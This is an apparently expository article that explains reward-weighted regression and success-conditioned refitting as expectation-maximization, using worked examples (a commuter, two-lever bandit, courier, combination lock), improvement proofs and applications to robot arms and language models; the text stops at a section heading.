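# Reward-weighted regression and repeated refitting on successful samples as expectation-maximization

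## What is the refitting loop, and what is it supposed to maximize?

Reward-weighted regression is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, where a learner uses rewards to learn how to act. The learner acts under its current decision rule and records what happens. It then gives more weight to the runs that went well, or discards the ones that went badly, fits a new rule that imitates the resulting data, and repeats the process with that rule. Other names for the loop include success conditioning, rejection sampling with fine-tuning and, when the learner is a language model, filtered self-training. Mathematically, it is a form of expectation-maximization, a statistical algorithm for estimating models with hidden variables.

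Each round of the loop imitates a selection of past behaviour without working out which action is best, so it is not obvious what the loop maximizes, or whether a sensible decision-maker would want to maximize it.

### The setting

Suppose a commuter has to be at her desk by nine. Each morning, before leaving home, she chooses between the train and the car. The train gets her there on time on eight mornings in ten. If she drives, the motorway is clear half the time, and then she is always on time. The other half of the time she meets a jam. If she stays on the motorway, she arrives on time one time in ten, and if she takes the back roads, three times in ten.

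The front door and the jam are *states*, written s, and the options open to her in each are *actions*, a. Her *policy*, π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose that for now she tosses a fair coin at both points. One whole morning, from door to desk, is a *trajectory*, τ: a complete run of states and actions. The habits of the traffic and the railway make up the *true dynamics*, P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. She can change her policy as she likes, but no choice of hers alters the dynamics. The probability of a trajectory is a product in which the two kinds of factor alternate:

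p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The setting is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, here 1 for arriving by nine and 0 for arriving late. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards. When runs have no natural end, authors usually multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, to keep the sum finite. The *expected return*, J(π), is a policy's average return over its own random choices and the randomness in the environment. In the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) states the field's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

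V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions, weighted by π(a|s). For the coin-tossing commuter, V in the jam is halfway between 0.1 and 0.3, so 0.2. Taking the car is worth Q = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the train is worth 0.8, and V at the front door is 0.7. Every run begins at the front door, so J is also 0.7. Both quantities change when the policy changes. If she always took the exit in the jam, for example, taking the car would be worth 0.65. Her best policy is to take the train every day, which gives an expected return of 0.8.

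*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) applies the same terms to text generation. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and success might mean a correct final answer. The dynamics are deterministic because the chosen token is added to the end of the text.

### The four steps

Write π_k for the policy after k rounds. One round, or *refit*, runs as follows.

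1. Sample trajectories by running the current policy π_k in the real environment.
2. Weight each recorded action by the return that followed it, or keep only the runs that succeeded.
3. Fit a new policy π_{k+1} to the weighted record by maximum likelihood.
4. Go back to step 1 with π_{k+1} in place of π_k.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. In practice, one maximizes the sum of the log probabilities, because the logarithm turns a long product into a sum. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) defines *reward-weighted regression* (RWR) as a weighted version of this, in which the new policy is the π that maximizes the average of R · log π(a|s) over the states and actions that π_k produces, where R is the return from that point on. The weights must be positive for this to make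 sense as a probability calculation. If the rewards have a known lower bound, adding a constant makes them positive.

*Success conditioning* is the version with a success-or-failure reward. Russo defines its target policy directly as a conditional probability,

π₊(a|s) = P(action a in state s | the run succeeded),

with the probability taken over runs of the old policy. When the reward is 1 or 0, weighting and filtering are the same operation, since a failed run gets weight zero and drops out. The two literatures grew up largely apart, but their updates coincide.

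The commuter can refit her policy by counting, without computing Q. Suppose she records 2,000 mornings and every frequency exactly matches its probability. She takes the train on 1,000 mornings and is on time on 800. She drives on the other 1,000. The road is clear on 500 of those, and she is on time each time. In the 500 jams, she stays on the road 250 times and is on time for 25, and takes the exit 250 times and is on time for 75. That leaves 1,400 good mornings, 800 by train and 600 by car. The policy that best fits these good mornings takes the train with probability 800/1,400, about 57%, so she still drives 43% of the time. In a jam, it takes the exit with probability 75/100. Its expected return is 0.725, up from 0.7.

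With two states and a table of probabilities, step 3 is just division. If the model is a neural network, step 3 is ordinary supervised training on the retained examples, which gives only an approximate fit. Much of the method's appeal comes from how easy this step is, since anyone who can train a model to imitate data can run the loop.

### Expectation-maximization

Dempster, Laird and Rubin gave expectation-maximization (EM) its name in 1977. The problem it addresses is estimation when part of the data is missing.

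Suppose a friend has two bent coins, A and B. In each of three rounds, he picks one at random, tosses it ten times and tells us the number of heads, but not which coin he used. He reports 8, 5 and 4. If we knew which coin he used in each round, we could estimate each coin's bias by counting heads. The coin used in each round is the *hidden variable*. EM starts from a guess, say that A lands heads with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and then alternates between two steps.

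The *E-step* uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior distribution, which is how probable each value of the hidden variable is given the data and the current guess. The set with 8 heads came from coin A with probability 92%, the set with 5 heads with probability 50%, and the set with 4 heads with probability 31%. The *M-step* re-estimates the biases by maximum likelihood, splitting each set of tosses between the coins in those proportions. Coin A receives about 11.1 heads in 17.3 tosses, so its estimated bias is 0.64. Coin B receives about 5.9 heads in 12.7 tosses, so its estimated bias is 0.46. These estimates become the new guess, and the cycle repeats. The probability of the reported data never falls from one cycle to the next, though in general EM may settle at a point that is not the best overall.

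A refit can be seen as a step of EM in which success is the observed fact and the course of the run is the hidden variable. The E-step infers how a successful run probably went under the current policy, such as how the commuter's morning went given that she was on time. Sampling runs from the current policy and keeping only the successful ones gives exact draws from the posterior over runs given success. The M-step fits the new policy to these runs.

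The mathematics of EM relies mainly on two standard tools. One is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q. It is the average, under p, of log(p/q), and it is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. It also depends on the order of the distributions. The divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads nine times in ten is 0.51, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.37. Maximum-likelihood fitting is equivalent to choosing the policy that minimizes the KL divergence from the weighted record to that policy.

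*Jensen's inequality*, applied to logarithms, is the fact that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. For 1 and 100, the base-ten log of the average is 1.70 and the average of the logs is 1. EM uses the inequality to replace the log of a sum, which is hard to maximize, with a lower bound that is easy to maximize.

The application of EM to rewards goes back to Hinton's relative payoff procedure of 1989, which Dayan and Hinton (1997) mapped onto EM in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the idea to robot arms and named it reward-weighted regression (RWR). Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, adapted the two steps of EM to deep neural networks. From 2022, methods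 such as STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, trained language models on their own correct answers. Štrupl and colleagues gave the first proof that RWR reaches an optimal policy in 2021. Further convergence results followed in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (September 2026) and in Brun and Sun's *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (October 2026).

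### Two questions that look different

Russo sums up the common idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Abdolmaleki and colleagues similarly describe the EM version as assuming that success has happened and inferring which actions probably led to it, instead of asking the usual reinforcement learning question of which actions will maximize reward.

Imitating successful mornings and maximizing the chance of success appear to be different problems, and a good solution to one can be a poor solution to the other. This is partly because the successful mornings reflect the commuter's habits. Suppose she starts out driving nine mornings in ten. Her on-time mornings are then 87% car mornings because she drives so much, and a policy that imitates them will keep driving 87% of the time, even though the best policy never drives.

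Luck is the more troubling part. Among the coin-tossing commuter's 1,400 good mornings, the motorway was clear on five in six of the drives, although it is clear on only half of all mornings. The train was on time for every train trip. Anyone who took these records as representative would overestimate how often the motorway is clear and the train is on time. Russo flags this as a source of errors, because successful runs are selected both for good actions and for "lucky draws" from the environment, and a policy that imitates the actions cannot reproduce the luck.

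Repeating the refit under the true dynamics connects the two questions. A refit copies only the choices. The next batch of mornings comes from the real road and railway, so the next weights reflect the rewards those choices get there. One refit raises the habitual driver's share of train journeys only from 10% to 13%, but the train's advantage compounds because each round multiplies the odds of her taking it by the ratio of its success rate to the car's. With exact frequencies, ten refits bring the train to just over half of her mornings, and further refits bring it as close to all of them as she likes.

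That result depends on the commuter having unlimited data, a policy she can set freely in each state, and a habit of taking the train at least occasionally from the start. Brun and Sun prove convergence to the best policy within the initial *support*, meaning the actions to which the first policy gives non-zero probability. If she had never taken the train, she would have no train mornings to imitate, and no number of refits would produce any. The choice of weight also matters, because the loop raises the average of whatever quantity is used as the weight. If she kept only the mornings when she was at her desk by half past eight, she would get more of those, even if her chance of arriving by nine fell.

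## Why does fitting to reward-weighted samples never lower the average reward?

The coin-tossing commuter's first refit raised her expected return from 0.7 to 0.725. Her two decisions and the traffic make it hard to see why the return could not have fallen. The reason is clearer in the case Dayan and Hinton treated, a problem with a single choice and no states.

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one pays 1 on average and the right one pays 3. Write y for the player's choice and θ for the parameters of her policy, so that p(y|θ) is the probability that she chooses y. E[r|y] is the average reward for choosing y. Her expected return, which Dayan and Hinton write as ρ, is

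ρ(θ) = Σ_y p(y|θ) · E[r|y].

If she pulls the levers equally often, ρ is 2. The most she can get is 3, by always pulling the right one.

### The relative payoff procedure

The update rule first appeared in Hinton (1989), *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of learning methods for neural networks. Hinton treated each connection in a network as a switch that is closed with some probability on each trial. The network runs with whichever switches are closed and receives a non-negative reward. After many trials, the *relative payoff procedure* sets each switch's probability of being closed to the fraction of the total reward received on trials when it was closed.

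For the levers, the rule is

p_new(y) = p(y) · E[r|y] / ρ.

The right lever pays three times as much as the left, so a player who pulls both equally often gets three quarters of her reward from the right one. After refitting, she pulls it three quarters of the time. Each refit triples the odds of pulling the right lever because of this threefold difference in payoff. Over the first three refits, the right lever's share of pulls rises from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.9 and 0.964, and her average payoff rises from 2 to 2.5, 2.8 and 2.93.

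Hinton also described a cautious version that updates after every trial. If the reward is R and a switch has probability p of being closed, this version raises p by εR(1−p) when the switch was closed and lowers it by εRp when it was open, where ε is a small number. The average change is ε · p(1−p) times the difference between the average reward with the switch closed and with it open. The relative payoff procedure changes p by the same amount, but with 1/ρ in place of ε. It therefore takes a large step in a direction known to increase the average reward only for small steps, and a large step might overshoot when many switches change at once. Hinton reported that the procedure always worked in practice, but added, "I know of no proof that it hill-climbs in expected reinforcement".

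He noticed the same rule in a simple genetic algorithm. Suppose each new candidate copies every component from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and selection then keeps the candidate with a probability equal to its fitness. The frequency of a component in the next generation is its frequency among the survivors, so this is success conditioning where success means survival.

### The proof

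Let θ be the current parameters and θ′ any others. Define

q(y) = p(y|θ) · E[r|y] / ρ(θ),

which is the share of the player's reward that comes from choice y. If the rewards are non-negative, so are the shares, and they add up to 1. For levers pulled equally often, they are 0.25 and 0.75.

The ratio of the new average payoff to the old one is

ρ(θ′) / ρ(θ) = Σ_y p(y|θ′) · E[r|y] / ρ(θ) = Σ_y q(y) · p(y|θ′) / p(y|θ).

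The second equality multiplies and divides each term by p(y|θ). The result is an average, weighted by q, of how much more often the new policy makes each choice than the old one did. (If the new policy makes choices that the old one never made, their rewards can only add to the left-hand side.) By Jensen's inequality,

log [ρ(θ′) / ρ(θ)] ≥ Σ_y q(y) · log [p(y|θ′) / p(y|θ)] = L(θ′) − L(θ),

where L(θ′) = Σ_y q(y) · log p(y|θ′).

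A refit maximizes L, because L is the reward-weighted log-likelihood times the constant 1/ρ(θ). The old parameters θ are among the candidates, so the maximizing θ′ cannot have a lower L than θ. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, so ρ(θ′) is at least ρ(θ).

The first refit of the lever policy raises L by 0.131, so the inequality guarantees that the average payoff grows by a factor of at least e^0.131, or about 1.14. The actual factor is 1.25.

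The inequality holds for every θ′, however far it is from θ, so even a large update cannot lower the average reward if θ′ scores at least as well as θ on L. This condition doesn't require a perfect fit, so the guarantee still holds for a policy that cannot reproduce q exactly.

Hinton's switches are a case of this kind. A choice y is now a whole setting of the switches, and the policy sets each one independently. Write m_i for the share of the reward that arrives while switch i is closed, and p_i for the new probability of closing it. L then splits into a separate piece for each switch,

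m_i · log p_i + (1 − m_i) · log(1 − p_i),

and each piece is largest at p_i = m_i. That is the relative payoff procedure, so the procedure maximizes L exactly and can never lower the average reward. The proof that Hinton lacked in 1989 is therefore the same one that covers a neural network trained on weighted samples.

When the policy can take any form, there is also a formula for the size of the gain. It follows from the proof of improvement that Štrupl and colleagues give for RWR. After a refit, the average payoff is the old average of E[r|y]² divided by ρ, so the gain is

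ρ_new − ρ = Var(E[r|y]) / ρ,

where the variance is taken over the old policy's choices. At the first lever refit the variance is 1 and the mean is 2, which gives the gain of 0.5. The gain is zero only when all the choices that the policy still makes pay the same on average.

### The same steps as expectation-maximization

In EM terms, the choice y is the hidden variable, and ρ(θ) takes the place of the probability of the observed data. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ρ is the probability of success, and q is the posterior over choices given success. Other non-negative rewards are not probabilities, but we can scale any bounded reward to lie between 0 and 1 without changing q or the best policy.

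The E-step computes q under the current policy, and the M-step chooses the θ′ that maximizes L. After the M-step, q still describes where the old policy's reward came from, so the next E-step recomputes it.

Xu (2025), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, restates the argument for language models that reason before they answer, with y as the full text of the reasoning and the answer. Xu's guarantee requires an exact E-step and an M-step that does not lower the bound. In practice, training only approximates these steps, using a finite number of samples and gradient updates.

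### Why the target has to move

The target q depends on the current policy as well as on the rewards. If the player instead used a fixed target, pulling each lever in proportion to what it pays, she would be following a rule called *matching*. She would pull the right lever three quarters of the time and earn 2.5 on average, below the maximum of 3.

From equal probabilities, the first refit lands on exactly this matching policy. The second refit goes further because three quarters of the pulls are now on the right lever, and these pulls bring in nine tenths of the reward. After k refits, the probability of each choice is proportional to

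p₀(y) · E[r|y]^k,

where p₀ is the starting policy. Matching stops at k = 1. As k grows, the best-paying choice crowds out the others, provided that p₀ gave it some probability.

Sabes and Jordan (1995), in *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching*, studied a different fixed target, proportional to exp(r/η), where η is a *temperature* and lower values favour high rewards more strongly. With η = 1, the target for the two levers gives the right one 88% of the pulls, for an average payoff of 2.76. Sabes and Jordan point out that matching such a target does not maximize expected reward at any temperature above zero. Even a policy that matches it perfectly still sometimes makes inferior choices, and a policy too simple to match it may converge to the wrong solution.

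They considered this useful early in training, because a policy that keeps trying inferior options continues to explore. In one of their tests, a model with two components had to learn the absolute-value function. Matching succeeded in every trial, while a standard gradient method succeeded in 48%, usually failing because it shut down one component too early. They proposed starting with a high temperature and lowering it as performance improves. By contrast, a moving target leads to the maximum in the lever problem, but each refit divides the odds of trying the left lever by three, even if the player has misjudged which lever is better.

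### Negative rewards and added constants

Suppose the left lever's average reward were −1 instead of 1. With equal pulls, ρ would be 1 and the shares of reward would be −0.5 and 1.5, which are not probabilities. The fit would also have no solution, because log p(left) would have a negative weight and the objective would grow without limit as the probability of the left lever approached zero.

The usual remedy is to add a constant to every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged but slows learning. If both levers pay 10 more, the payoffs are 11 and 13, and each refit multiplies the odds of choosing the right lever by 13/11 instead of 3. The first refit raises its share from 0.5 to only 0.542, and the third raises it to 0.623. The player needs 20 refits to pass the 0.964 she reached in three with the original payoffs. Learning slows because the gain from a refit is the variance of the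 payoffs divided by their mean, and the constant raises the mean without changing the variance.

Subtracting a constant from the payoffs speeds up learning. Subtracting 1 from both makes the left lever's average payoff zero, so a single refit eliminates it. This is ideal if the player knows the averages exactly, but if she has only estimated them, she may eliminate the better lever, and no later refit can bring it back.

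### Limits of the guarantee

Dayan and Hinton point out that the relative payoff procedure does not rely on gradient ascent, and that their guarantee holds even for large parameter changes. Gradient methods such as REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) instead take small steps that follow, on average, the gradient of the expected return.

Both approaches can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Hinton claimed only that the cautious version of his rule reaches a local optimum. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that the average reward never falls but not that it reaches its maximum. The lever player can set the probability of every choice separately, but a policy that sets 12 switches independently has only 12 probabilities to cover 4,096 combinations, so it cannot favour two very different combinations without also favouring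 mixtures of them.

Dayan and Hinton call the procedure a "static" algorithm, meaning that it deals with one choice and its immediate reward, and they claim a guaranteed increase only under certain circumstances. One important condition is that the refit uses exact averages. Suppose the left lever always pays 1, while the right one pays 30 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3. A player who tries each lever ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no payout from the right one. Her refit would then drop it for good, and her true average payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

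### From levers to robot arms

The levers are always the same, but a robot arm needs different commands in different positions, so Peters and Schaal let the policy depend on a state s. They kept the reward immediate and treated the distribution of states as fixed, so the same proof applies with π(a|s) in place of p(y|θ).

Their policy is linear with Gaussian noise:

a = φ(s)ᵀθ + noise with variance σ².

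Here a is the motor command, φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state, and the noise makes the robot try slightly different commands. For a single motor, the log-probability of a recorded command is −(a − φ(s)ᵀθ)²/(2σ²) plus terms without θ. Maximizing the weighted log-likelihood over θ is therefore the same as minimizing the weighted squared error,

Σ_i w_i · (a_i − φ(s_i)ᵀθ)²,

where w_i is the weight on sample i, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. This is ordinary weighted regression, and it has an exact solution:

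θ_new = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY.

The rows of Φ are the state descriptions φ(s_i), Y lists the commands, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. The new noise variance σ² is the weighted average of the remaining squared errors.

If the state never changes, φ(s) is 1 and the solution is a weighted average of the commands. Suppose the robot tries commands of 2, 4 and 6, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new policy centres on 5, with a variance of 1.8. Without the weights, it would centre on 4, with a variance of 2.67. The refit has moved the policy towards the better commands and reduced its exploration.

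The application was *operational space control*, in which an engineer specifies how the robot's hand should move and the controller computes the joint commands. Formulas for these commands exist, but they need an accurate model of the arm's masses and forces, and small errors in the model can make the arm unstable. Peters and Schaal wanted to learn the commands from data instead.

An arm with spare joints can produce the same hand movement in infinitely many ways. Ordinary regression averages the recorded commands, and the average of two commands that work in different postures may work in neither. Peters and Schaal divided the arm's positions and velocities into small regions and fitted a separate linear controller in each. Averaging is safe within a region, but the controllers in neighbouring regions could still learn different ways of making the same movement, depending on the data each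 received.

Peters and Schaal used the reward to resolve this. They treated the hand acceleration that each command had produced as the acceleration requested, which made every record a correct answer to some request. The reward then only had to favour the least effortful answers, so it penalized the squared size of the command, measured from a default that pulls the arm towards a resting posture. Because the same preference applied everywhere, the regional controllers agreed with one another.

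This penalty has no lower limit, so adding a constant cannot guarantee a positive reward. Peters and Schaal instead used an exponential weight and adjusted its sharpness during learning. In a one-dimensional example, the adjustment made learning four times faster. They assumed that such a transformation leaves the best policy unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues later showed that this is not true in general.

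They tested the method on two simulated arms, using random movements to collect the first data. An arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of training, and its commands were almost identical to those from the exact formula. An arm with seven joints followed its path nearly as well, but its commands were further from the optimum. The 2007 paper reports about six hours of training for the seven-joint arm, while Peters and Schaal (2008), in *Learning to Control in Operational Space*, report that 60 minutes was enough.

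The 2008 paper also describes a test on a real arm, a Mitsubishi PA-10, using a simpler version of the task in which the controller sets joint velocities. The arm learned while tracing the figure of eight. Its hand followed the path about as accurately as under the standard formula, although its joints moved somewhat differently.

These experiments show that the weighted fit is practical on a difficult control problem. They are weaker evidence about how it compares with other learning methods, because the benchmark on the arms was the exact formula, not another learning method. They also leave out delayed rewards. Each command was scored immediately, whereas the reward for the commuter's decision to drive comes only after traffic has affected the trip. Peters and Schaal expected the method to extend to such problems by learning from whole trajectories.

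## Why does refitting not learn to count on luck?

When the commuter arrives on time, it is partly because of her choices and partly because of the traffic, and she can repeat only her choices. Refitting can help her only if it separates the two, even though she has no model of the traffic.

### Separating choices from chance

Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, extended Dayan and Hinton's argument from single choices to whole runs. A run τ takes the place of the choice y, and its return R(τ) takes the place of the payoff. With the policy's factors grouped apart from those of the dynamics, the probability of a run under a policy π is

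p(τ|π) = p(s₀) · Π_t π(a_t|s_t) · Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),

where Π_t means the product over all steps t. The expected return J(π) is the sum of p(τ|π) · R(τ) over all runs. As before, returns must not be negative.

The E-step computes each run's share of the return under the current policy:

q(τ) = p(τ|π_k) · R(τ) / J(π_k).

Jensen's inequality then gives the same bound as it did for the levers:

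log [J(π) / J(π_k)] ≥ Σ_τ q(τ) · log [p(τ|π) / p(τ|π_k)].

The two probabilities in the last ratio contain the same starting factor p(s₀) and the same dynamics factors P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t), because the commuter faces the same roads whichever policy she follows. These factors cancel, so the M-step only has to maximize

Σ_τ q(τ) · Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t).

This is the log-likelihood of the recorded actions, with each run weighted by its return. The commuter can compute it from her diary without estimating how often the motorway jams, because the jams have already affected which mornings went into the diary and which of those ended well.

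Furmston and Lever (2015), in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, give the bound in a form that holds for any distribution q over runs:

log J(π) ≥ H(q) + Σ_τ q(τ) · log [p(τ|π) · R(τ)].

Here H(q) is the entropy of q, the average of −log q(τ). The E-step holds π fixed and raises the right-hand side by changing q. The best q is the share of return defined above, which makes the two sides equal at the current policy. The M-step then holds q fixed and raises the right-hand side by changing π, so J cannot fall.

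### The update in a single state

Suppose a run earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the policy can set its action probabilities independently in each state, the M-step reduces to counting in each state separately. Across successful runs, the best-fitting probability of an action in a state is the fraction of visits to that state in which the policy chose that action.

Write d_k(s) for the average number of visits to state s per run under π_k. On each visit, the policy takes action a with probability π_k(a|s), and the run then succeeds with probability Q_k(s,a). Each run therefore contributes, on average, d_k(s) · π_k(a|s) · Q_k(s,a) visits that both take action a and end in success. Adding these up over all actions gives d_k(s) · V_k(s). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

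π_{k+1}(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · Q_k(s,a) / V_k(s).

For the coin-tossing commuter in a jam, this formula gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.75 of taking the exit, the same figure she got by counting. Štrupl and colleagues derive the same formula for RWR with any positive rewards, when each action is weighted by the return from that point on.

Q_k is an average over the true dynamics. With a reward only at the end,

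Q_k(s,a) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) · V_k(s').

When a commuter refits her choices to the mornings she arrived on time, a clear motorway counts in the car's favour only as often as it happens. Jams count against the car because most of those mornings are missing from the on-time record, which lowers the car's share of it. An action that works only with luck that comes one time in ten will appear among the successes a tenth as often as she tried it.

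The formula also leads to a stronger guarantee than the bound on J provides. Štrupl and colleagues prove that a refit does not lower the value of any state, and that it raises the value of every state in which the actions the policy takes differ in Q. If the commuter follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one, the formula for the lever player's gain applies in state s, with Q_k in place of the payoff, so her expected return from s is at least V_k(s). The same reasoning applies at every later step, so following the new policy throughout cannot be worse than following the old one.

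At the front door, following the new policy for only the first step raises her chance of arriving on time from 0.7 to 0.714. The further rise to 0.725 comes from handling jams better, which raises the value of the jam state from 0.2 to 0.25. The guarantee for every state requires a policy that can differ freely from state to state. If one rule must cover two states that need different actions, a refit may raise the value of one and lower the value of the other, and only the guarantee on J remains.

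### Where the luck is

For a success-or-failure reward, q can be written as a product of three parts:

q(τ) = [p(s₀) · V_k(s₀) / J(π_k)]
 × Π_t [π_k(a_t|s_t) · Q_k(s_t,a_t) / V_k(s_t)]
 × Π_t [P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · V_k(s_{t+1}) / Q_k(s_t,a_t)].

The value of the final state is R(τ), which is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. When we multiply everything out, the intermediate V and Q terms cancel, leaving p(τ|π_k) · R(τ)/J(π_k), which is the definition of q.

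The middle line is the refitted policy. The bottom line contains the *posterior dynamics*, the frequencies with which one state follows another within successful runs:

P(s'|s,a, success) = P(s'|s,a) · V_k(s') / Q_k(s,a).

This is Bayes' rule. Transitions to states with a high chance of success are more common among successful samples than among all samples, and transitions to states from which success is impossible never appear. Among the commuter's on-time drives, the frequency of a clear motorway is 0.5 × 1/0.6, or five in six, as she found in her records. The top line shifts the distribution of starting states in the same way, towards those from which success is likely.

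The M-step keeps the middle line and discards the other two. The next record then comes from the true dynamics P.

### The road and the bridge

Suppose a courier can reach a town by a road, which is open one day in two, or by a bridge, which is open one day in five. He cannot tell in advance whether either is open, and a failed attempt uses up the day. He starts by choosing between them with a fair coin, so he reaches the town on 35% of days.

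On the days he succeeds, the route he took was always open. The posterior dynamics therefore give both the road and the bridge a success rate of 1. If he plans with these figures, he has no reason to prefer the road. If the bridge is a slightly shorter walk, he will take it every day, and his success rate will fall to 20%.

In any problem of this kind, every action that has any chance of success is certain to succeed under the posterior dynamics, so a planner that relies on them cannot tell a safe action from one that rarely succeeds. This is the extreme case of *optimism*. The same mistake is less obvious when someone trains a model only on successful runs to predict what happens next, then searches that model for a good plan.

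Refitting uses the same successful days but copies only the choice of route. Of every 35 successes, 25 are by road and 10 by bridge, so the new policy takes the road with probability 25/35. Each further refit multiplies the odds of taking the road by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

| Refits | Probability of taking the road | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.459 |
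| 3 | 0.940 | 0.482 |

The success rate approaches 0.5, which is the best the courier can do. He never estimates how often either route is open. He comes to choose the bridge less often because he fails to arrive on four in five of the days he chooses it.

This protection depends on the weight. An exponential weight, for example, can lead the loop to favour gambles.

Early attempts to plan by probabilistic inference had trouble on this point. In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) point out that two methods that condition on reaching a goal after a fixed number of steps do not maximize expected return. Attias (2003) chose the most probable sequence of actions given the goal, and Verma and Rao (2006) chose the most probable complete explanation, which includes the states as well.

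In a variation on the courier's problem, relying on the single most probable explanation of success leads to the wrong choice. Suppose the road opens when one of five crews clears it, and each crew does so on one day in ten, never on the same day as another. The road is still passable half the time. But a successful run by road with a particular crew has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while a successful run by bridge has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The single most probable success is therefore by bridge, even though the road is open more often. The courier avoids this error by adding up all the successful runs that begin with the same choice, as the refit does.

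*Control as inference* methods also condition on good outcomes, and their exact posterior also contains tilted dynamics. Russo notes that the practical versions avoid this by holding the dynamics fixed and optimizing only the policy, as maximum a posteriori policy optimization does.

### The states in the successful record

Copying only the actions does not make the successful record a fair sample of what the new policy will meet. Russo distinguishes the states visited in successful runs of the old policy from the states that the refitted policy visits when it runs. The number of visits to s per successful run is

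d_k⁺(s) = d_k(s) · V_k(s) / J(π_k).

The coin-tossing commuter is in a jam on 25% of all mornings, but on only 0.25 × 0.2/0.7, or about 7%, of her good mornings. Under the refitted policy, she drives on 43% of mornings and meets a jam on half of those drives. She is therefore in a jam on 21% of mornings, three times the share among her good mornings.

If she keeps a table of probabilities, this makes no difference. She can learn how often to take the exit from even a few good mornings with jams, as long as their frequencies are exact. It matters more for a neural network, which fits all the states together and makes some error in each. Štrupl and colleagues observe that the weighted fit gives more weight to states that the old policy visited often and that have a high value. Jams are rare and have a low value, so the network gets little training on them.

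Russo bounds the cost of an imperfect fit. Let Δ be the amount by which the fitted policy's average loss on a successful run exceeds that of the exact refit, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the actions. The success rates of the two policies then differ by at most

√(M · Δ / 2).

M is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the exact refit visits a state to how often the successful runs did. (Russo's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses it as given here.) For the commuter, M is 3. With Δ = 0.01, her success rate could differ from that of the exact refit by up to 0.12, compared with 0.07 if M were 1. This bound is a worst case, but it shows how a small error on the training record can grow when the record contains few of the difficult states.

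Russo puts M at 1 whenever the dynamics are deterministic, as they are when a language model appends tokens to a text. This is correct for a single starting state, but a random starting state reintroduces chance. Suppose half the prompts are easy and the model solves 90% of them, while the other half are hard and it solves 10%. A tenth of the successful answers used for refitting then come from hard prompts, but half the prompts the refitted model receives are hard, so M is 5.

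### When nothing is left to chance

If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to one known state, so Q_k(s_t,a_t) = V_k(s_{t+1}). The update becomes

π_{k+1}(a_t|s_t) = π_k(a_t|s_t) · V_k(s_{t+1}) / V_k(s_t).

To find the probability of a whole run from a given start under the new policy, we multiply these factors together. The values telescope, meaning that each V above a line cancels with the V below the next one. Only the last and the first remain:

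Π_t π_{k+1}(a_t|s_t) = Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t) · V_k(s_T) / V_k(s₀),

where s_T is the final state. If a deterministic check decides success, V_k(s_T) is 0 for every failed run. The new policy therefore gives failed runs zero probability, and one exact refit is enough for it to succeed every time. The only requirement on the old policy is that it had some chance of success from that start.

A lock with three dials of ten digits each opens on 1-2-3 and on 4-5-6. Someone who turns the dials at random opens it twice in a thousand tries on average. In her successful tries, the first digit was 1 about half the time and 4 the rest of the time. A 1 was always followed by 2 and 3, and a 4 by 5 and 6. If she copies these choices, she opens the lock on every try.

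She has to remember what she has already dialled. If she chose each digit independently, her refitted policy would pick 1 or 4, then 2 or 5, then 3 or 6. Only two of those eight combinations open the lock, so she would succeed 25% of the time. The result also assumes exact frequencies. At the start she opens the lock only once in 500 tries on average, so she needs thousands of tries to collect even a few examples.

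Random errors in the check would have a similar effect to random dynamics. Suppose a student gives right and wrong answers equally often, and a careless marker passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. The passed answers are 91% right, so a student who imitates them will still be wrong 9% of the time. A second refit raises the share of right answers to 99%. The student gradually stops relying on lucky passes because wrong answers pass less often than right ones.

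A single exact refit could do so much for a language model that answers one prompt because both the dynamics and the check are deterministic. It cannot do as much for the commuter, since nothing she chooses can make the train reliable.

### Rewards along the way

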